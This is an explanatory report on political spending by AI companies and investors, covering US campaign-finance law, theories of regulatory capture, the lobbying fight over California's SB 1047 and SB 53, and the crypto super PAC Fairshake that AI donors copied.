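# AI industry super PACs and political spending on AI regulation

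## How money can lawfully influence American elections and laws

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the people who run and finance them, became large political donors before the American congressional elections of November 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), published that September, puts their gifts to super PACs and dark-money groups at more than $180 million. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A dark-money group is a nonprofit that can pay for political work without publicly naming most of its donors. The total covers gifts to these groups, whether or not the groups had spent the money. Campaign Legal Center is an advocacy organization that wants much tighter limits on such giving. The donors include the AI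 developers OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

Congress and the state legislatures were meanwhile debating how to regulate these companies. A few donors are therefore paying to influence who writes the rules for their own businesses. Most of the money supports lawmakers who oppose state AI laws, and some supports lawmakers who want stricter ones. American law permits donations of this kind and size. Whether they change policy, and whether it would be wrong if they did, are separate and harder questions.

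### The rules in dispute

The rules that matter most here apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A law might require such a company to publish a safety plan that explains how it will test a model for severe dangers and what it will do if the tests go badly. It might also require the company to report serious incidents to the government, or to let an outside auditor check whether it followed its plan. Penalties make these requirements enforceable, since a company that faces no fine for ignoring its safety plan is following it more or less voluntarily.

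Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can void every state's rules on AI safety with a single statute. It can replace them with federal rules or just forbid the states to act. A developer that would have faced a state audit might then face a federal one, or none. Supporters of preemption point to the cost of complying with many different sets of rules. When the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, its two leaders complained of a force out to "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

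### Four legal channels

The most direct way to support a candidate is to give to the campaign, which federal law strictly limits. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law, lists the current limits in *Contribution limits*. An individual, however wealthy, may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–2026. Primary and general elections count separately, so the limit for an ordinary race is $7,000. A traditional political action committee (PAC), which pools donations and passes them on to several candidates, may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Corporations may not give to federal candidates. One person may give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year, plus up to $132,900 a year for each of three special accounts. Campaigns and parties must disclose their donors.

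Super PACs may accept contributions of any size from individuals, corporations, unions and other PACs, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, though individual donors must be citizens or green card holders (Political Law Briefing, 2026). The money pays for independent expenditures, meaning spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign. A super PAC must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year. It then reports its donors and spending to the FEC, monthly or quarterly in an election year, and reports large ad purchases within a day or two. These quick reports show what the committee bought and whom it supported or attacked, but not who paid. If a donor gives in the last weeks of a campaign, voters may therefore not learn the donor's name until after the election. Super Lawyers' *How To Form a Super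 PAC* points out that donors can also give through a limited liability company, so even a disclosed name may not reveal who provided the money.

A "social welfare" nonprofit, organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, offers donors more privacy than a super PAC. Anyone may give it any amount. It may lobby, advertise on issues and make independent expenditures, as long as politics is not its main activity. The FEC sets no contribution limit on independent expenditures by groups that are not political committees, but it may require those groups to file reports. The nonprofit's annual tax return, which often becomes public long after the election, gives totals without donors' names. A 501(c)(4) may also give to a super PAC. The super PAC's report then names the nonprofit, but the public usually cannot trace the money any further. Leading the Future set out to use both a super PAC and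 a 501(c)(4).

A company can lobby lawmakers, their staff and federal agencies whether or not there is an election. It may hire as many lobbyists as it likes and pay them any amount. Congress can require lobbyists to register and report their work, but it cannot ban lobbying. The quarterly federal reports list the client, the sums, the bills and the chambers or agencies contacted, but not which members the lobbyists met or what they asked for.

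### Why independent spending has no limit

The present system rests on two court decisions from early 2010. Citizens United, a 501(c)(4), had made a film attacking presidential candidate Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand around the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate within 30 days of a primary. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down both that ban and the wider ban on independent expenditures by corporations and unions. Five of the nine justices joined that part of the ruling, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*.

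Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC, 558 U.S. 310 (2010)*, builds on *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 decision that upheld limits on gifts to candidates but rejected limits on independent spending. Kennedy argues, roughly, that political speech costs money, so a ban on spending is a ban on speech, and the government needs a compelling reason to impose one. Preventing corruption could be such a reason, but he defines corruption as a quid pro quo, an official favor in exchange for money. A gift to a candidate can be part of such an exchange, but an ad that the candidate did not arrange, and might not find helpful, is less likely to be given in return for a favor. Kennedy also notes that the record in an earlier campaign-finance case ran to more than 100,000 pages and held no direct example of a vote traded for an expenditure.

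Kennedy accepted that spenders might win goodwill, but wrote that "Ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, wanted a broader definition of corruption. According to Justia's summary, he foresaw special interests effectively blackmailing politicians by threatening attack ads. Kennedy's argument about coordination does not seem to resolve that worry, because such a threat works without coordination as long as the lawmaker knows the money is there. The majority also did not hold that independent spending has no effect on policy. Kennedy wrote that there would be "cause for concern" if officials surrendered their best judgment to it, but that a ban on speech was not a permissible remedy.

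Eight justices in Citizens United upheld the disclosure rules, and Kennedy relied on them, reasoning that voters could see who was funding whom and judge for themselves. Spending through dark-money groups, which hides the donors, considerably weakens that part of his argument.

*Citizens United* freed independent spending but left in place a $5,000 yearly cap on what one person could give to a political committee. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned to collect money from individuals and spend it only on independent ads, challenged the cap. In 2008 a trial judge had sided with the government, reasoning that nominally independent groups could become conduits for selling access. After *Citizens United*, that reasoning no longer held. On March 26, 2010, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can the contributions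 that pay for it. The decision, which gave rise to super PACs, struck down the cap on contributions to such groups but, according to the FEC, upheld the requirements that they register and report.

The Supreme Court went further on June 30, 2026, when it struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates in *NRSC v. FEC*. The Court again held that only quid pro quo corruption can justify restrictions, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* explains that the ruling leaves the caps on gifts to parties in place. Parties may attract more money as a result, but Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect super PACs and 501(c)(4)s to remain popular.

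### What would count as capture

Judges in these cases looked for a bargain, while economists and political scientists have more often studied the resulting policy and whether it amounts to capture. Lawmakers or regulators are captured when the influence of the industry they oversee leads them to persistently serve it against the public interest.

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, which proposes that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Stigler thought that firms wanted subsidies, fixed prices, curbs on substitute products and, above all, barriers against new rivals. In one test, he examined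 the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, as would be expected if legislatures cared only about their highways.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think Stigler was far too quick to infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it, since almost any rule benefits somebody. They require three things before anyone diagnoses capture: an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and intent and action by the industry effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Few cases meet all three requirements. The closest they find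 is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, as Stigler had noted, admitted no new trunk airline after its creation in 1938, and even there they think the third element is hard to prove.

Under this test, ordinary advocacy can succeed without being capture. Suppose AI developers persuade a legislature to drop an audit requirement by arguing that nobody yet knows how to carry out the audits, and the change saves them money. If they were right about the audits, the public lost nothing and no capture took place. If they were wrong and knew it, the change could count as capture, but the lobbying reports would be the same in both cases.

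The first element is the hard one for AI, because the two sides disagree about what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) objects more generally that the standard definition of capture presupposes an answer to that question. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as the measure of the public interest. That works for an agency that neglects its legal duties, but it helps much less when the fight is over whether to pass a statute.

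Donors on both sides of the AI debate can be suspected of seeking some form of regulatory capture. In Stigler's version, firms seek regulation, and a large developer that funds a push for stricter rules might likewise welcome costs that smaller rivals cannot bear. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or removed. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts. They also think that deregulation by elected lawmakers, which would include a vote in Congress, is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can approve or punish it.

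### Three routes from money to a vote

Suppose the House votes on a bill to void state AI safety laws, and a fictional member named Ellery votes yes, as an AI super PAC wanted. The super PAC's donors' money could have led to that vote in at least three ways.

One is selection, which means gaining influence by changing who wins an election. In this version, Ellery ran for an open seat against the author of a state AI law. The super PAC spent $2 million on ads, perhaps about health care, that didn't mention AI, and Ellery won the primary by 900 votes. She had disliked state AI laws for years, so nobody changed her mind. The signs of selection are a competitive race, heavy spending, and a loser who would credibly have voted the other way. Spending the same $2 million in a safe seat, where the winner is all but certain beforehand, wouldn't change who wins, although it may earn some gratitude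 from the winner.

Deterrence is influence gained when lawmakers change their conduct because they fear that money will be spent against them. Suppose Ellery has held her seat for ten years and likes the state laws. Last spring, a colleague who had written a strict AI bill lost a primary after many attack ads. Ellery drops her plan to sponsor a similar bill and votes to preempt the state laws. FEC records show no super PAC spending in her district. Carpenter and Moss include this mechanism in their survey, citing models in which officials who want to serve the public back off under threat of retaliation. A sign of deterrence is that lawmakers who were not attacked change their behavior soon after someone else is attacked. Unfortunately, much of the evidence consists of things that did not happen, such as bills that no one introduced. Deterrence can also be cheap, because one well-publicized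 defeat might move dozens of members, and in that case spending totals understate the influence.

The last is access, meaning the meetings, information and drafting help that donors and lobbyists obtain from officeholders. In this case, Ellery has no view on AI, and her one overworked aide covers both technology and agriculture. A developer's lobbyists bring her a briefing, an estimate of compliance costs and a draft amendment. She finds them convincing, partly because nobody else has briefed her. The evidence of access is in lobbying reports, her office calendar and bill text that matches the company's draft. Donations may have helped the lobbyists get the meeting, but she was persuaded mostly by their information, which may have been correct. Access is therefore the hardest of the three to distinguish from ordinary advocacy.

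Ellery's recorded vote is yes in each of these cases. It would also be yes if she had never met a lobbyist or worried about an ad, and simply thought one set of national rules was better than fifty sets of state rules. The super PAC would probably have backed her then too, since donors like to support people who already agree with them, so a match between donations and votes is weak evidence of influence by itself. To tell these cases apart, one would need some idea of how she would have voted without the money. Useful evidence would include her statements before the super PAC existed, the margin in her last race, and the date of any change in her position.

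## Lobbying by AI companies and investors before the super PACs, 2023–2024

Until late 2024, AI companies sought influence mainly by hiring lobbyists and by writing to and meeting with officials. Campaign Legal Center dates the industry's heavy spending on candidates from that point, when the industry turned to Donald Trump's incoming administration. The biggest fight before then was over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic dangers from the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. No AI super PAC existed yet, so the fight gives some idea of what the industry could achieve without one.

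### Early lobbying in Brussels and Washington

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate subcommittee to license the most capable models. OpenAI had been seeking lighter treatment in Europe. In June 2023 Time magazine, citing European Commission documents, reported that the company had sent officials a white paper in September 2022, while they were working on the EU AI Act. Some drafts would have put general-purpose systems in the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries heavy duties. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although some uses of it might be. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 kept general-purpose models out of that category and gave their makers separate duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered. The final Act still requires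 developers of the largest models to test them for severe risks and report serious incidents.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, was more open about its politics. Horowitz wrote in December 2023 that the firm would support candidates who favored technology and oppose those who wanted to stifle it, regardless of their other positions. In July 2024 the two founders published "The Little Tech Agenda", which argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". The label only partly fits the firm, which also has ties to larger companies. Its investments include OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, according to *Marc Andreessen*, a profile by Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence.

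Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024, according to The American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch. Few other venture investors lobbied on this scale. Partway through 2025, the firm had spent another $1.49 million, while Sequoia Capital, a rival of similar standing, had spent $120,000.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The version that reached Newsom, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to any model that took both more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, took about a fifth of that many operations. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, a model covered by the bill would also have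 taken on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency would have revised the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

Before training a model, the bill required the developer to protect it against theft and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable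 risk of critical harm remained. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and switching off every copy of the model under its control.

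The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to stop. To judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", courts were to consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

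### How the bill changed

Wiener amended the bill at least nine times. The first versions set up a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 to 1. In August, as the bill came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Wiener dropped the regulator and the perjury clause. He also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care, and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

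Anthropic had proposed some of these changes. In July it had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could punish a developer for an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong. In an August 21 letter to Newsom signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still objected to court orders before any harm had occurred, the customer checks required of cloud providers, the short deadline for incident reports, possible overreach through the audits, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

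Anthropic, like everyone else, had a commercial interest in the bill. Stigler's theory explains little here, because the bill mostly exempted the small rivals that costly rules would have hurt. A more plausible advantage is over Meta. Meta lets anyone download its models, while Anthropic keeps its own on servers it controls, so rules about what happens to copies of a model would have burdened Meta more. Nothing in the letter shows that this was Anthropic's motive, and the rules would have applied to Anthropic too.

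Other supporters of SB 1047 had less to gain. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are among the founders of modern AI research, and their colleagues called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no government permission before training. Elon Musk came out in favor in late August, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies later urged Newsom to sign. After he vetoed the bill, three advocacy groups that had campaigned for it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

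The Assembly passed the final version of the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The opponents and their claims

Andreessen Horowitz paid a Sacramento firm, Axiom Advisors, $129,750 to lobby against the bill, according to Revolving Door Project. That is far less than the tens of millions Andreessen Horowitz later gave to super PACs. It also campaigned against the bill in public. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025) describes Andreessen Horowitz as the mastermind of a campaign "full of misleading and false claims" and says that Ron Conway, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was also involved. Transformer is a newsletter hostile to the industry's lobbying, but at least some of the campaign's claims can be checked against the bill.

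The best-known claim about the bill was that developers risked prison. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, warned in a June letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill still contained a perjury clause then, so someone who knowingly lied to the state in a certification could in principle have gone to prison. An honest developer whose model somebody misused would not have committed perjury. The clause was removed in August, and the final text provides only civil remedies.

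Opponents also warned that the shutdown rule would make open models illegal, since nobody can switch off a model once other people have downloaded it. The final text limited the rule to copies that the developer controlled. Small firms that trained their own models were also exempt unless they spent more than $100 million on computing power.

But the argument about open models does not depend on misreading the bill. If Meta wanted to publish a covered model, it would have to take reasonable care that neither the model nor copies altered by other people posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone could strip out the safeguards a day after release, and Meta could not monitor or recall those copies. No court has settled what reasonable care means in that situation, so Meta's lawyers might advise against publishing. Start-ups that build products on free models would then lose access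 to those models, even though the bill never mentions such start-ups. This is a claim about how Meta would behave, so citing the $100 million threshold does not rebut it. Supporters could reply that the bill excluded harms to which the model made no material contribution, and that a model too dangerous to publish safely should stay unpublished. It is uncertain whether the bill would have stopped only such models.

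The large developers mostly wrote letters. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, and Google also expressed concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. OpenAI said the bill created legal uncertainty and wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Trump rescinded one of those efforts, President Biden's executive order on AI, on January 20, 2025, less than four months after the veto, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

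Opposition from Newsom's own party in Washington was probably more damaging. Eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked him on August 15 to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, publicly opposed it the next day. The August amendments did not win them over. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

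### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) opened his veto message of September 29 by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they did something harmless.

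The first half of that objection describes the bill accurately. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold after 2027, but the bill would still not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. This is an odd reason for a veto, though, because it implies that the bill covered too few developers, while the investors complained that it threatened too many. Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

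Two weeks before the veto, Newsom had been closer to the investors' position. He told a Salesforce conference that he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. He did not mention open source in his veto message.

### SB 53, the law that followed

Newsom asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on rules for frontier models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

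| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
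| Release | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No prohibition; the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Shutdown | Required capability | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks | None |
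| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may matter a good deal if the most capable systems stay inside the companies for months. It also lets the attorney general enforce safety plans that had been voluntary, but developers can largely decide what their plans contain. SB 1047 would have held them to a standard of care set by law, with an auditor checking compliance, and would have forbidden some releases outright. The penalties differ even more for expensive models. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could have cost $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under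 SB 53.

SB 53 also resolved three of Anthropic's remaining complaints by dropping the cloud checks, lengthening the reporting deadline and narrowing the whistleblower rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, though it had warned in its 2024 letter that if a law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 requires only a little more than transparency. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 53 too, but it became law.

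### Why the stricter rules failed

Lobbying alone does not explain the veto well, because the companies and investors could not stop the bill from passing both chambers by about three to one. They did win concessions from legislators through ordinary access. Anthropic is the clearest case because it asked for specific changes in writing and then listed which ones it had received. The concessions may also have improved the bill, since a new agency writing detailed safety rules in 2024 would have had little established science to rely on.

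Expert criticism alone does not explain much about Newsom's veto either, because experts disagreed about the bill. He could have cited Li against it or Hinton in favor of it. After the veto, he chose Li, a prominent critic of the bill, as one of his advisers.

Newsom most likely vetoed SB 1047 because he judged it economically and politically risky, and lobbying made the risks look greater. There is reason to doubt that his published objection, that the bill ignored small but dangerous models, was decisive, because he later signed SB 53, which has the same fault. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also exempts most smaller companies from its main duties. It did, however, drop the duties that the industry found most threatening. Even without lobbying, a governor with national ambitions had reasons to avoid a fight with his state's richest industry, and Democrats in Congress had already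 made a veto politically easier.

This case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for demonstrated capture. There is evidence of industry intent and of a shift toward what the industry wanted, but there is no agreed account of the public interest and no evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill if the companies had said nothing.

### Federal lobbying totals

The number of companies lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to federal disclosure data from the research group OpenSecrets cited in TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that 3,570 lobbyists, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025.

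Frontier developers initially spent very little on lobbying. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, compared with $3.57 million for Google and $5.99 million for Meta.

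From July to September 2026, the latest period reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), barely more than the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). The recent growth therefore comes more from the newer companies than from Meta.

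Andreessen Horowitz spent $660,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Revolving Door Project, which also lists $385,000 in fees to five outside firms that quarter. The $660,000 probably includes those fees, because a company with its own lobbyists normally counts payments to outside firms in the total it reports.

These federal totals leave out many of the ways companies and investors try to influence policy. They exclude state lobbying, which is reported separately, so they don't include the $129,750 that Andreessen Horowitz spent against SB 1047. They also exclude advertising and most public campaigning. Trade association dues may appear only in the association's own report. An executive who occasionally speaks to officials does not have to register as a lobbyist, and Andreessen's seat on Trump's council of science advisers involves no spending that a lobbying report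 would show.

The totals also overstate how much was spent on the fight over safety rules, because companies do not divide their spending by subject. Meta's $5.99 million also paid for work on child safety and privacy. Anthropic lobbied on export controls during a quarter in which the Commerce Department had imposed them on its models, forcing it to take them offline, and it would have needed lobbyists for that whatever it thought about state laws. The totals do not show which side a company took either, since money that Anthropic spends asking for safety standards is counted together with money that Andreessen Horowitz spends opposing them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article notes that some of the companies favor more oversight.

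## Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors copied

While fighting SB 1047 in 2024, Andreessen Horowitz also gave about $47 million to cryptocurrency super PACs, according to Molly White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (2026). White, a software engineer and writer, tracks technology companies' political spending and is a harsh critic of the crypto industry. The main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, gets nearly all its money from Andreessen Horowitz, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple. Its apparent success in 2024 persuaded AI investors to copy it.

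### How the method works

Fairshake's backers raise a very large fund early. The network entered 2024 with about $85 million, more than the super PACs of the National Rifle Association and the gun-control group Everytown had raised combined (Fortune, 2024). It entered 2026 with $193 million, including $64 million left over from the previous campaign.

They also make sure politicians know about the fund, since it can deter only those who have heard of it. A former Coinbase employee told the New Yorker that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto: "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", as quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). A group can also announce money before receiving it. In September 2025 a newer crypto group, the Fellowship PAC, said it had $100 million in commitments. Its filing for the rest of that year showed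 no receipts, and by the end of March 2026 it had reported about $11 million.

Fairshake concentrates its spending on a few races, usually ones with a prominent critic of the industry. It also spreads smaller sums over many candidates in both parties who would probably win anyway, which White calls a "back the winners" strategy. This spending rewards friendly legislators and raises the network's win rate. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, chooses whom to endorse in much the same way. Of the 39 candidates it endorsed in 2024, 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

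Fairshake has two affiliated super PACs. Defend American Jobs supports Republicans and Protect Progress supports Democrats, so the industry loses less when control of Congress changes. In 2024, Protect Progress spent a combined $20 million on the Democratic Senate candidates Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Fairshake's ads seldom mention crypto, because few voters choose a senator on that basis. One ad for the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno promised that he would support Donald Trump's economic agenda and deal with the border. An exception was in California, where Fairshake sent online ads to crypto owners urging them to vote against Representative Katie Porter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

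### Porter and Brown in 2024

Porter, a Democrat and an ally of the crypto critic Elizabeth Warren, was running for an open Senate seat. Fairshake spent $10,044,813 against her before the March primary, according to the *California Senate election* page of White's tracker, Follow the Crypto. Fairshake called her a fake and a hypocrite in its ads. It also accused her of taking campaign money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies, though Fairshake itself runs on corporate money.

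Porter finished a distant third behind Adam Schiff and Steve Garvey, and only the top two advanced to the November election. According to The Columbian's *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary*, Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress", while Porter blamed billionaires for rigging the election. Both had reasons to exaggerate the effect of the ads, and she finished so far behind that she would quite possibly have lost without them. But other legislators could see that a critic of crypto had faced $10 million in attack ads and lost, which may have been enough to make them careful.

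Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a more important target because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which gave him a lot of control over which crypto bills advanced. Defend American Jobs spent $40,134,927 supporting his opponent, Moreno, according to Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election*. Moreno, who had founded a company that puts car titles on a blockchain, won by just over 3.5 percentage points.

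To change that result, the ads would have had to move a little under 2% of voters from Brown to Moreno. That is possible, since Brown led by five points in a June poll and by two in October, after most of the ads had run, according to Fox Business' *Pro-crypto super PAC becomes largest spender in Ohio Senate race*. But Trump won Ohio by more than 11 points, so Brown was already running well ahead of his party, and undecided Republicans might well have chosen Moreno without the ads. NOTUS's *Sherrod Brown Eclipsed Jon Husted’s Fundraising* (2026) reports that all sides together spent more than $500 million on the race, so the crypto share was about 8% or less.

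*Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* (Cappelletti, 2025) quotes Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, as writing that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chairman, thanked an audience of crypto executives for getting rid of Brown. "Literally, the industry put Bernie Moreno in the Senate," he said. But Scott was speaking to donors and had reason to flatter them by exaggerating their influence.

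### What produced the GENIUS Act

Eight months after the election, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major American law written specifically for crypto. It regulates companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 in June 2025, and the House passed it 308 to 122 on July 17. Trump signed it the next day.

Fairshake's effect on who won seats explains little of the bill's passage, although the sequence of events makes it look as if the industry bought the result. The three Senate candidates whom Fairshake's network supported most heavily in 2024 were Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin. If all three had voted no, the bill would still have had at least 65 votes, five more than it needed to overcome a filibuster. In the House, it had more than 90 votes to spare. Brown's defeat probably did not decide who ran the Banking Committee either,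 because Republicans won 53 Senate seats and would have taken the chairmanship even if he had kept his.

White points to two Florida Republicans whom crypto super PACs supported in special elections in early 2025, Randy Fine with $1.67 million and Jimmy Patronis with more than $500,000. Both then voted for the GENIUS Act and a broader crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, which White presents as an immediate return on the investment. Their votes are weak evidence of a return, because almost any Republican in those seats would have voted the same way. House Republicans voted 206 to 12 for GENIUS and 216 to 0 for CLARITY, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 17, 2025* (2025).

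The change of president mattered more. In 2024 Congress passed a measure to ease the rules on holding crypto for customers, but President Biden vetoed it. Days later, Coinbase gave Fairshake another $25 million, according to Fortune's *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024). Trump had promised to make the United States the crypto capital of the planet, and he gave Congress an August deadline for a bill. His family also had a stake in World Liberty Financial, a crypto company with its own stablecoin.

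Some House Democrats had voted for FIT21, a crypto market bill, in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and 102 voted for GENIUS. Senate Democrats' handling of GENIUS looked more like bargaining than panic. In May 2025, a bloc of them who had backed the bill blocked it, and it passed only after new negotiations, according to Fortune (2025).

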